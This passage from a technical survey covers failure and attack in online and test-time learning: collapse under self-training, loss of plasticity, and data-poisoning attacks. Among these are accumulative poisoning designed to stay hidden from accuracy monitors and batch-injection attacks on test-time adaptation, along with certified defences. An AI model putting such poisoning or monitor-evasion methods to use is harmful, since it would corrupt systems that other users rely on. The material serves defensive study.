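*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) goes further and reports little forgetting when robot-control models simply learn one task after another by reinforcement learning. Forgetting returned when the researchers removed any one of several conditions, including a large pretrained model and on-policy training. Much of the data in a live stream, such as new documents or other people's clicks, does not come from the model, so training directly on that data does not bring the on-policy benefit.

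### Models that learn from their own predictions

Test-time adaptation has no correct labels to learn from, so many methods use the model's own predictions. Tent, the method on which many others build, reduces the entropy of the predictions, which means that it makes them more confident. For two classes, let z be the model's score for the first class and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) its probability. The gradient of the entropy with respect to z is

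−z·p(1 − p)

Gradient descent therefore raises z if it is positive and lowers it if it is negative. This makes the model more certain of its existing prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

Because the model uses the same weights for every image, updates can push it towards predicting a single class. If noise makes every photograph look slightly more like a dog, the updates shift the weights towards "dog", and the model starts classifying borderline cats as dogs. A model can reach the lowest possible entropy, zero, by predicting "dog" with full certainty for every image.

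Niu and colleagues found that a model updated on photographs with heavy artificial noise gradually assigned nearly all of them to one class. The gradients suddenly grew as this collapse began and then fell almost to zero, so further updates could not undo it. The same method remained stable with moderate noise.

Hoang and colleagues reproduced the feedback loop with two overlapping clusters of points, a lower one centred at 0 and an upper one centred at 2. Their classifier labels each point and then moves the centre of the chosen cluster towards it. The classifier stayed accurate on its own, but when the researchers deliberately relabelled 10% of the correctly recognised upper points as lower, the clusters eventually merged into one, centred at 1. If the share of upper points among those labelled "lower" had stayed at 10%, the lower centre would have settled at 0.2. But each shift made the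 classifier label more upper points as lower, so the share rose and the centre kept moving.

Such a failure may take a long time to appear. Hoang and colleagues ran RoTTA, which had worked well on correlated batches, through the same sequence of corruptions 20 times. Its error rate rose from 24.6% to 70.3%, and from the seventh pass on it did worse than the model that never adapted. The collapsed model labelled most animals as deer and most vehicles as aeroplanes.

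Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a longer test, in which one corruption fades into the next over 7.5 million images. They compared adaptation methods with a baseline, also called RDumb, that restores the original weights every 1,000 updates. It uses the same loss as a method called ETA, a refinement of Tent that skips unreliable and repetitive predictions. EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent at three levels of difficulty:

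| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty) | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb (ETA with resets) | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA had looked stable on an older test a tenth as long, with an accuracy of 43.8%. EATA did not collapse on the longer test. But with a different network, a vision transformer, EATA's accuracy on the medium level was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb.

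Language models can collapse in a similar way. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on problems without giving it the answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and every solution that reached the most common final answer earned a reward of 1. At its best, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems it had not trained on. But on a difficult set of 17,398 training problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. The reward rose sharply at the same time because the model had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every problem.

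*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model that answered 0 both to a question about a sugar solution and to one about a spinning wheel. Its written reasoning contained the correct results, but all its attempts agreed on 0, so they earned the full reward. Once all attempts agree, further updates can't correct the model, because they depend on how much the attempts' rewards differ.

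Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single question, voting drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) points out that real training combines many questions in each update, so independent errors can cancel. In its experiments, wrong majority answers to new questions became correct about three times as often as they would have from resampling alone.

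Both results can hold, because errors that differ between questions cancel, while a shared habit such as answering 0 grows stronger with every question. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the lack of a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable still limits the design of these methods.

### Loss of plasticity

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and it can occur even if the network remembers everything it learned before. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) showed that the loss can be severe on a sequence of thousands of image-recognition tasks. One suspected cause is that some units stop responding. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If that happens for all the data, its gradient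 is also zero, so training can't reactivate it by changing its own weights. The paper's remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets selected units while the rest of the network keeps learning.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. The models trained on eight languages in a repeating cycle, starting with English and then Chinese, with 5 billion tokens of each language. At the end of each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to measure how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy.

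At first, practice with other languages helped most of the larger models learn Vietnamese, but all the models eventually got worse at it. The two smallest declined immediately after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters did so only after the seventh. The number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins was roughly

T = 1.3 × 10^(−5) × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts that it would begin after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, and after 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. These sizes lie well outside the tested range, although the predictions are consistent with earlier results from Springer and colleagues (2025) on models of those sizes.

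Models also declined when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. With the mixture, the 27-million-parameter model did take longer to fall below its initial performance, 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion. Inactive units don't fully explain the decline either. They made up more than 95% of one layer in a mid-sized model, but in the 12-million-parameter model their share did not increase after the fifth cycle, while performance kept getting worse.

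For most online learners, this danger develops more slowly than collapse. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on a billion tokens a day would take about five years to reach the predicted onset, whereas the mathematics model collapsed after a few hundred updates.

### What resets cost

Restoring the original weights undoes all of this damage, but it also discards anything useful the model has learned since. RDumb works well because ETA adapts quickly. Press and colleagues found that ETA reaches its best accuracy after about 200 updates, so with a reset every 1,000 updates, the model spends about a fifth of its time getting back to that level. In their tuning experiment, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. Resets this frequent would do much more harm on a task that takes thousands of updates to learn.

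Later work confirms that resets are hard to outperform. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on five long image streams. The reset method RDumb had the best average accuracy, 53.3%, with batches of 64 images. With batches of 10, it reached 46.2%, behind the best method's 48.8%.

Lim and colleagues reduce this drawback by resetting only when collapse seems near. Their method measures how strongly the predictions in each batch concentrate on a few classes and compares this with a running average. When concentration is unusually high, the method restores the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. It restores more layers when concentration is further above the average. It also pulls important weights back towards values learned earlier.

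They added this method to ROID and tested it on the hardest version of the stream that Press and colleagues designed. Accuracy rose from 12.5% to 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for resets at fixed intervals. When the corruptions changed at unpredictable times, selective resets raised ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 21.6%, while fixed resets slightly reduced it to 16.0%. False alarms did little harm in their tests, and making the alarm more sensitive even improved accuracy.

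### What anchoring costs

Anchoring keeps the model near its original weights all the time. The simplest form adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from those weights. In the linear example, with local data at (1, 1), the model then settles at (1 + d, d), where

d = 1/(2 + λ)

Without a penalty, d is 0.5. With λ = 2, it is 0.25, which halves the new error at (0, 1). But the model now predicts 1.5 for the local data instead of 2, so it has learned only half of the change. If the doubling is permanent, the error on the local data will remain as long as the data look the same.

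The results of Press and colleagues show the same trade-off. On the shorter test, the penalty in EATA lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points compared with ETA. On the medium level of the longer test, it raised accuracy from 1.1% to 35.4%.

Many adaptation methods use a weaker anchor, a second copy of the model called the teacher. The teacher supplies the labels that the first copy, the student, learns from. After each update, the teacher's weights typically become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the student's. The original weights therefore make up 0.999^n of the teacher after n updates, which is 37% after 1,000 and less than 1% after 5,000. The student's errors gradually enter the teacher and make its labels worse.

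Sójka and colleagues compared a teacher model whose weights change during adaptation with one that keeps its original weights. The student model learned to match the teacher's predictions on differently altered versions of each image. When the usual sequence of corruptions ran 20 times, accuracy was 7.9% with the changing teacher and 31.3% with the frozen one, compared with 18.0% without adaptation.

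Freezing the teacher in the full CoTTA method, however, reduced accuracy on the same sequence from 52.8% to 35.4%. The advantage of a moving teacher may be temporary, though. A version of CoTTA whose teacher moves ten times more slowly did better than the version with a frozen teacher over 20 repetitions, but had fallen well below it by 100 repetitions.

PeTTA, the method that Hoang and colleagues propose, compromises by tightening the anchor as the model drifts. Its error rate stayed near 23% throughout the 20 passes on which RoTTA failed. On the long stream from Press and colleagues, Hoang and colleagues reported an accuracy of about 36% for PeTTA and 25% for RDumb, but Sójka and colleagues later measured 13% for PeTTA and 37% for RDumb. The RDumb results may differ because Hoang and colleagues describe it as resetting after every 1,000 images, whereas the original resets after every 1,000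 batches of 64. That would not explain the difference in PeTTA's results.

For language models, Shafayat and colleagues tried the equivalent of a frozen teacher. They labeled all the problems once, before training, by majority vote over the original model's answers, and kept those labels fixed. Training was much more stable than with constantly updated labels and reached about the same accuracy. They also avoided most of the damage by stopping when accuracy peaked, and needed correct answers to only 1% of the problems to find that point.

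Reinforcement learning often anchors a model by penalising KL divergence from the original model, but only on inputs from the current task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this prevents forgetting only if the new inputs resemble the old ones. In the linear example, the weights (0, 1) give the same predictions as (1, 0) whenever x1 = x2, so a penalty on local predictions would be zero even though the model now relies entirely on the wrong input. The paper proves that keeping KL divergence small on the old task's inputs limits forgetting, but measuring it requires access to those inputs.

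Anchoring each weight according to its importance is also difficult in large language models, because it requires estimating that importance for billions of weights. *MSSR* (2026) gives this as one reason replaying old examples has become the more practical choice. Replay protects only what the stored examples cover. If the linear model also trains on the old example (1, 0), whose correct value is 1, it reaches the weights (1, 1). These fit both the old example and the quirk perfectly, but the error at (0, 1) is 1, twice as large as without replay.

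## Attackers who watch the learner, and provable limits on them

An adaptive attacker, who watches each update, can do at least as much harm as a static one, who plans in advance, because the adaptive attacker can ignore the updates and follow the same plan. Someone who poisons a fixed dataset also usually cannot control the order in which the model learns from it. How much watching helps depends on the learner and the attacker's goal.

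The network monitor caps every value at 20. An attacker who wants to raise the average estimate does best by always sending 20, so watching the learner doesn't help. Watching does help if the attacker wants the estimate to be as wrong as possible in either direction, because the attacker can see when chance has made it too low and push it lower still. In a neural network, a data point's effect can depend much more strongly on the current weights, so an attacker may gain more from knowing them.

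### Poisoning as a control problem

Control theory is about steering a system over time, and Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe attacks on online learners in its terms. The state of the system is the current model θ(t) together with the honest data point z(t) that has just arrived. The attacker's action is to replace z(t) with another point a(t), and the update rule then produces the next model:

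θ(t+1) = F(θ(t), a(t))

Each step has a cost for the attacker:

cost(t) = w × (distance of the model from the attacker's goal) + (size of the change from z(t) to a(t))

The weight w is how much the attacker values the goal compared with keeping the changes small. The attacker seeks a rule for choosing a(t) that minimises the total cost over time, with later costs counting slightly less. Because each action affects all later models, the action with the lowest immediate cost can lead to a higher total cost.

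In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied an easier version of the problem, in which the attacker knows the whole stream in advance and may change a limited number of points. They attacked linear classifiers on four two-class problems, including handwritten digits and spam, with streams of 400 points. Without an attack, every classifier was more than 90% accurate. Attacks that exploited the order of the data did more damage than flipping labels or using a standard attack for fixed datasets.

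The best time to attack depended on the learning rate. When the attacker cared only about the final classifier and the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the most damaging changes came near the end of the stream. When the rate fell quickly, they came at the start, and the attacks were more effective. A learner that estimates an average shows the same pattern. If it sees 400 points at a constant rate of 0.1, the first point has practically no weight in the final estimate, but at a rate of 0.1/t, where t is a point's position in the stream, the first has over 200 times as much weight as the last. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging the classifiers from the second half of the stream to reduce the influence of any small group of points, but they did not test this.

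Real attackers do not know the future. The attacker that Zhang and colleagues designed estimates future data from past data, plans a sequence of changes, makes only the first, and plans again when the next point arrives. They tested it on a learner that tracks the centres of two clusters of numbers. The true centres were −1 and +1, the learner started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to drive the estimates out to −3 and +3. The table shows the attacker's total cost over 500 steps:

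| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Minimises the cost of the current step | 3,372 |
| Plans 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Uses a rule learned by reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

The planner came within 1% of the attacker who knew the future. It made large changes at first to move the centres quickly, then small ones to hold them in place. The short-sighted attacker never made the large early changes. In ten further tests on real datasets, the planner matched the attacker who knew the future in all seven where it could look 80 steps ahead.

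These attackers could alter every data point, so the results do not show what someone who controls 1% of the traffic could do. The models were also small, with at most 30 input features, and the researchers allowed up to 24 hours of computing for 300 steps. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) found that existing attacks of this kind either needed too much computation for long streams of high-dimensional data or required knowing the entire clean stream.

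Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an attacker loses by not knowing the distribution of honest data. This limit is proportional to the error ε in the attacker's estimate of that distribution, but the constant is large. With their discount factor of 0.99, the limit is lower than the largest possible total cost only if ε is below about 0.01. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence than the theorem does that an attacker's ignorance of future data offers the learner little protection.

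### Damage that stays hidden until one update

Many operators watch a model's accuracy and stop training if it falls. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack to get past such monitoring. Suppose that g_test is the gradient of the loss on test data and g_batch the gradient on the next batch. For a small learning rate, an update changes the test loss by approximately

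−η (g_test · g_batch)

Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so their product is positive and the loss falls. The attacker gradually moves the weights to a point where accuracy is still nearly normal but the two gradients oppose each other. The next batch then damages the model, even if nobody has tampered with that batch. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) adds that spreading the effect over many updates avoids conspicuous changes to individual samples.

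The researchers tested the attack on a network that classifies small photographs into ten categories. In the most severe case, after 1,000 poisoned updates, a single update on a clean batch reduced accuracy from 82.1% to 27.7%. This test simulated federated learning, in which users' devices send gradients to a central server. The attacker altered those gradients directly. Without the preparation, a direct attack in a single update reduced accuracy only from 83.4% to 72.1%.

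An attacker who can only alter images slightly does much less damage. With changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range, a direct attack caused a drop of 2.9 percentage points in one update, and a prepared attack caused a drop of 12. In a test where the attacker altered only 10% of the images in each batch, the drop was 6.2 points.

Limiting the length of each gradient also helps. The fall to 27.7% occurred with a limit of 10. With a limit of 0.1, accuracy after the final update was 81%, but such tight limits slow ordinary training. Neither the limit nor the accuracy monitor checks how the model will respond to the next batch, which is what the attacker manipulates.

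### How far false labels can pull a learner

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, worked out how far an attacker who controls labels can move a simple model. A "teacher" model supplies the true labels, and a "student" model learns from them online. The attacker wants the student to imitate a third model, the target. For each batch, the attacker replaces the true label y with a mixture of y and the target's label y*:

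(1 − a)y + ay*

The label is correct when a is 0 and entirely the attacker's when a is 1. C is the penalty for changing labels relative to the attacker's gain, so a low C means a strong attack.

For linear models and very large batches, the best attack has a simple solution. If the attacker keeps a constant, the student settles a fraction a of the way from the teacher to the target. The attacker's long-run cost is then proportional to

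(1 − a)² + Ca²

The first term is the remaining distance to the target, and the second is the penalty for changing labels. The sum is lowest at a = 1/(C + 1).

This smooth formula can produce a sudden failure. Suppose the student classifies inputs by the sign of its output, and the attacker wants the opposite of every correct answer. The student's output is then 1 − 2a times the correct one. That factor is 0.05 at C = 1.1, so the output is very weak but every classification is still right, while at C = 0.9 it is −0.05 and every classification is wrong. An operator who monitored only accuracy would have no warning before it collapsed.

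Small batches make the attack stronger. For batches of P examples, an attacker who considers only the next update moves the student, on average, by a fraction

1/(CP/(P + 2) + 1)

At C = 1, this is 50% for very large batches, 55% for batches of ten and 75% for single examples. When examples arrive one at a time, the attacker can concentrate on inputs where a false label has a large effect. These differences average out when a single value of a applies to a whole batch. If the attacker can set each label separately, the advantage returns at any batch size.

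Margiotta and colleagues also consider an attacker who controls only a share ν of each batch. The fraction becomes

1/(CP/(νP + 2) + 1)

With ν = 5% and C = 1, this is 4.8% for very large batches and 13% for batches of 20, in which the attacker controls one label. The formula allows labels of any size, so an attacker could still move the student almost all the way if the attack took little enough effort. If false labels must lie between the true value and the target's, a 5% share cannot move a linear student more than 5% of the way with large batches, however little effort the attack takes.

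The researchers then attacked image classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens or cats from dogs. They retrained all the weights of two small models and only the last layer of two larger networks. In every case, accuracy collapsed once C passed a critical value, and smaller batches made the attack more effective. The attacker controlled all the labels in these tests, and the learners had no defences.

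In this study, an attacker that looked one step ahead did almost as well as one that knew the future, whereas the short-sighted attacker of Zhang and colleagues achieved very little. The difference probably comes from how much weight each attacker gave the next step. A change to a slow learner persists for many updates, so Margiotta and colleagues' attacker gave the next step extra weight, about 50 times the normal amount in the linear experiments. The attacker of Zhang and colleagues gave it no extra weight. Attackers therefore do not always need planning that takes a lot of computation, and a defender cannot rely on that computation as a barrier.

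### Two opposite results for bandits

Two papers seem to disagree about how well bandit learners, which see only the result of the option they choose, withstand small corruptions. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, showed that an attacker can control two standard algorithms with very little corruption. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, designed a learner whose performance declines only gradually as corruption increases.

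| | Jun and colleagues | Lykouris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Two standard algorithms | A redesigned algorithm |
| What the attacker knows before changing a reward | Which option the learner chose | Only the probability of each option |
| How the paper measures corruption | Change to the chosen option's reward | Largest change to any option's reward in each round |
| Result | Total changes of order log T control almost every choice in T rounds | Regret grows in proportion to total corruption, up to logarithmic factors |

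The attack by Jun and colleagues promotes an inferior option much as Ma and Zhou's does in the first section, but it lowers the other options' rewards only just enough to make them look worse. The learner soon stops trying them, so the attacker rarely has to act. Suppose there are two options, the better one pays 1 unit more on average, and rewards vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. According to the paper's theorem for UCB, an algorithm that favours options whose rewards could plausibly be high, the attacker can, with 95% probability, make the learner pick the worse option in all but about 150 of ten million choices. The attacker changes rewards by at most about 190 units in total, while the learner loses almost ten million.

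In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, Zuo (2020) reduced the total change to rewards needed to attack UCB to the order of √(log T), where T is the number of rounds. Zuo also proved the first lower bound on this total, which shows that the attack is close to optimal.

Standard algorithms base most of their decisions on a short period of early exploration, so a few false rewards at that stage can make the learner abandon the best option for good. Lykouris and colleagues address this weakness with an algorithm that runs several layers in parallel, each with its own estimates. Some layers decide quickly but tolerate little corruption. Slower layers receive only a small, random share of the rounds. A layer that receives a fraction p of the rounds also receives, on average, a fraction p of the corruption, so if p is 1% and total corruption is 100 units, the layer receives about one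 unit. When a slow layer rejects an option, the faster layers must reject it too.

The algorithm does not need to know the amount of corruption in advance. The paper also proves that a learner that keeps the usual logarithmic regret on clean data cannot avoid linear growth in regret.

The randomness protects the learner only if the attacker must act before the learner chooses. Suppose the learner tries an option in a random 1% of rounds. An attacker who sees each choice has to alter the option's reward only in those rounds, but one who must commit beforehand has to alter it in every round. In one of the paper's examples, a bot searches for terms that bring up a competitor's advertisement and then does not click on it. The bot sees the advertisement before it acts, so it has the knowledge that Jun and colleagues assume.

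Later work dealt with this stronger attacker. Many bandit algorithms divide each observed reward by the probability of choosing that option, so for an option with a 1% probability, a change of one unit counts as 100. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* overcomes this for learners that describe each of K options with d numbers. If total corruption is at most a known amount C, regret is at most of the order of

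√(dT log K) + dC

up to further logarithmic factors. The second term matches a proven lower limit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms are equal when C is √(T/d), or about 316 units over a million rounds with d = 10.

Bounds in which corruption adds a separate term go back to *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) and have become the standard benchmark, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026). More flexible learners may have weaker guarantees. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) covers a broad class of models that take the situation into account when choosing an option, but in its bound the number of corrupted rounds C multiplies T:

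√(TD(C + log|F|))

Here D measures the problem's difficulty and |F| is the number of candidate models. With T = 1,000,000, D = 1 and log|F| = 10, corrupting 100 rounds more than triples this quantity, from about 3,200 to 10,500. The attacker in this analysis also has to choose the corrupted rounds in advance.

### A limit for attackers with a constant share

All these bandit bounds depend on total corruption, which keeps growing if an attacker controls a constant share of the data. Bose and colleagues prove limits for this case, in which each point comes from the attacker with probability ν. The attacker knows everything that has happened so far and may send any point in a permitted set, such as values between 0 and 20.

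The next model depends only on the current model, the attacker's point and chance, so the attack is a Markov decision process, the standard framework for step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. In the long run, an attacker who uses only the current model can do as well as one who remembers the whole history. The worst case is the solution of a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all constraints are linear. Its unknowns are how often each combination of model and attacker's point occurs. The constraints require the model to enter each state as often as it leaves it, and the goal is to maximise the average loss.

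This programme has infinitely many unknowns, so solving it directly is rarely possible. But every linear programme has a dual, a second problem that gives upper limits on the first. Here, one can choose any function V that assigns a number to each model, and the paper's Theorem 1 states that

average loss ≤ max over θ and a of { ℓ(θ) + E[V(θ′)] − V(θ) }

where ℓ is the loss the attacker wants to increase, a is the hostile point and θ′ is the next model. In a steady state, V is as likely to rise as to fall in the sense that its average change is zero. Adding its expected change to the loss therefore leaves the long-run average the same, and an average cannot exceed the largest value. A good V is high for bad models. When the loss is high, the updates then tend to lower V, and the two effects partly cancel.

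### The limit for the network monitor

For a learner that estimates one average, a few lines of algebra give the limit. Let x be the error in the estimate, r the greatest distance between a hostile value and the honest average, and s² the variance of honest values. The loss is x². With V = Ax², the expression in Theorem 1 becomes

x² + A[(1 − η)²x² + 2η(1 − η)νxa + η²(νa² + (1 − ν)s²)] − Ax²

where a is now the hostile value measured from the honest average. The worst choice of a is r in the direction in which the estimate is already wrong. Maximising over x and then choosing the best A gives

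average squared error ≤ (m + √(m² + n))²

with m = (1 − η)νr/(2 − η) and n = η[νr² + (1 − ν)s²]/(2 − η).

Suppose that honest requests average 10 kilobytes with a standard deviation of 2, hostile ones lie between 0 and 20, and the attacker's share is 5%. The table compares this limit with an attacker who sends 20 every time without watching:

| Learning rate η | Squared error without attack | Attacker always sends 20 | Limit for any attacker |
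|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

An attacker who watches the estimate and always pushes it further from 10 does better than one who always sends 20, but still cannot exceed the limit in the last column. The advantage almost disappears at low learning rates, because the estimate fluctuates less and leaves fewer errors to exploit. The limit on the error itself then approaches νr, or 0.5 kilobytes, like the limit for Kloft and Laskov's detector with a fixed accepted region.

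Bose and colleagues also consider adding random noise to each update as a defence. They report that it clearly reduced the error under attack in tests that estimated averages in 20 dimensions. Their theorem does not explain this result, because noise can only raise the limit. In the example with η = 0.1, adding noise with the same standard deviation as the honest data raises the limit from 0.92 to 1.19. Independent noise cannot reduce the squared error under the best attack either, since it adds variance and the attacker can see the resulting estimate. The attacker in the tests may therefore not have been using the best strategy.

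### Linear classifiers and the experiments

For classification, Bose and colleagues analyse a linear model that learns from examples of length at most 1. A penalty of strength σ shrinks the weights at every step. An update with step size η multiplies their length by 1 − ση and then adds at most η, so weights that start no longer than 1/σ never grow past that length. This alone limits the loss to at most 1 + 1/σ, but for the penalties in the experiments that limit is between about 18 and 334, which is too high to be useful.

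Theorem 1 can give a tighter limit, but the update rule makes the maximum hard to compute. The model learns from an example only if its prediction is wrong or not confident enough, so a small change in the weights can determine whether it updates. For the hostile point, the researchers treat the cases with and without an update separately. For honest examples, they replace the yes-or-no condition with a variable that can take any value between 0 and 1. This includes situations that the original rule doesn't allow, so the limit remains valid but may be higher than necessary.

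They computed limits for three image datasets, with attackers who controlled 1% to 5% of the data. They chose the learning rate and penalty by balancing normal performance against the certified limit on related tasks, such as other pairs of digits when the task was telling ones from sevens. They then tried three attacks, two that followed the gradient of the attacker's goal and one that flipped labels. The measured loss always stayed below the limit, as it should. The gap could mean that stronger attacks exist, that the limit is too loose, or both.

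They also tested a simple reward model, which predicts how people would rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness or correctness. A frozen language model converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and only a linear classifier on top learns, so the limit still applies.

These guarantees do not cover sudden failures. In the test by Pang and colleagues, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points for one update. If that happened once in every thousand updates, average accuracy would fall by only 0.05 points. The guarantees also do not cover bursts of hostile data or drift in honest data, and neither do the earlier limits for the network monitor and for Kloft and Laskov's detector.

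### Why deep networks are still out of reach

Theorem 1 holds for any update rule, including one that trains a deep network. But to compute a useful limit, someone would have to find a suitable V and then prove the maximum over all possible weights and hostile points. For a network with a million weights, even a quadratic V has about 500 billion coefficients. A search for bad combinations of weights and points can't prove the maximum, because it may miss the worst one. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work and suggest that AI could help find V, as it has already found similar functions in the study of dynamical systems.

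Certificates for neural networks exist, but they address a different threat. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) considers ensembles in which each network trains on a separate part of the data and the networks vote, so one false label can affect only one vote. The paper uses knowledge of the networks' internal workings to calculate how many false labels the ensemble can withstand.

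*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certificates to text. Each certificate gives the number of training examples an attacker must corrupt to change the next words of an answer, or to make an AI agent issue a different valid command to a software tool. The paper certifies tool commands when 0.5% of the data are poisoned. In another test, over 90% of certificates for passages of at least 20 tokens held against nine corrupted examples.

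A certificate that covers every possible choice of nine corrupted examples also covers an adaptive attacker who picks them one at a time, provided that the honest examples stay the same. But an attacker who supplies 1% of a stream of 1,000 examples a day sends ten a day, so the guarantee lasts less than a day. The limits of Bose and colleagues hold indefinitely because each update also shrinks the influence of earlier data.

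## Test-time adaptation: how a few inputs change the predictions for others

An attacker can poison test-time adaptation without controlling any labels, because the model learns from unlabelled images. The model also usually adjusts to a whole batch at once, so one user's images can change the prediction for another user's unaltered photograph. This cannot happen in a frozen network, because it classifies each image on its own.

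### How images in a batch affect each other

Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, a batch-normalisation layer turns an activation z, one of the network's internal values, into

z′ = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation, and γ and β are learned weights. A frozen network uses the μ and σ stored during training. The simplest adaptation method, test-time normalisation, recomputes them from the current batch. This helps when fog, for example, shifts the activations of all images in a similar way, but it makes the output for each image depend on the other images in the batch.

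Suppose each of the 200 images in a batch produces one activation at some point in the network. The 190 honest activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker's ten images each produce a value of 20. The batch then has mean 1 and a standard deviation of about 4.5. With γ = 1 and β = 0, normalization now turns an honest activation of 1 into 0, while without the attack it would have stayed at 1. Many networks next set all negative values to zero. If the honest activations follow a bell curve, half of them would normally stay positive, but only 16% do during the attack. A deep network repeats these steps in dozens of layers.

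Gradient steps also let one image affect the predictions for others. Tent updates γ and β with the gradient of its entropy loss, averaged over the batch. In a batch of 200, each image supplies only one of the 200 gradients, but its effect on γ and β carries over to later batches, whereas μ and σ are recomputed for each batch. An attacker who relies on μ and σ therefore has to get an input into the same batch as the victim's, while a poisoned gradient step can harm people who arrive later.

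### Forcing an error on someone else's image

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gave the first demonstration. Its attacker knows the model's parameters and can see the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. The attacker picks one honest image and a wrong label for it, then adds malicious images to the batch. The attacker computes the resulting μ and σ in every layer, uses them to check how close the model is to giving the honest image the wrong label, and adjusts the pixels of the malicious images to bring it closer. The attacker repeats these last three steps many times without changing the honest image.

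Most experiments omitted the gradient step from this calculation because a single step barely changes the weights. The attacker therefore did not need to know which adaptation method the victim used.

The researchers attacked six methods on three standard collections of artificially distorted photographs. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain small images in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet-C has larger ones in 1,000. The table shows how often the model gave the chosen image the chosen wrong label, as a range across the six methods:

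| Malicious images in a batch of 200 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2.5%) | | | 57.9–80.8% |
| 10 (5%) | 23.2–25.9% | 26.1–46.8% | 92.8–99.5% |
| 20 (10%) | 45.7–55.5% | 71.6–93.7% | 100% |
| 40 (20%) | 82.9–92.8% | 99.9–100% | |

Attacks with the same 5% share almost always succeeded on ImageNet-C but failed in about three of four trials on CIFAR-10-C. Test-time normalisation alone was at least as easy to attack as the methods that add gradient steps, so the batch statistics must account for most of the effect. Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with more normalisation layers are easier to exploit. On CIFAR-10-C, 40 malicious images succeeded in 93% of trials against a network with 28 such layers and in 79% against one with 16.

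An attacker can also try to make predictions worse in general. Twenty malicious images raised the error rate on the honest ImageNet-C images from 47.8% to 79.0% for test-time normalisation, and from 45.5% to 75.0% for Tent. A less noticeable version of the targeted attack also tries to keep the other predictions correct. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded in more than 75% of trials, while accuracy on the other honest images fell by about 2 percentage points.

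The malicious images in these tests could look like anything. When the researchers let each pixel change by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, which is almost invisible, the attacker needed 32 images instead of 16 for near-certain success on ImageNet-C. Checking uploads by eye would therefore offer little protection.

### Poisoning without access to the model

In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who can send images to a model but can't see its parameters, its answers or anyone else's images. The attacker knows the adaptation method and has a dataset similar to the target's training data. They use this dataset to train their own classifier as a surrogate, then alter images until these would disturb the surrogate. The altered images often disturb the target too, even when the two networks have different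 designs.

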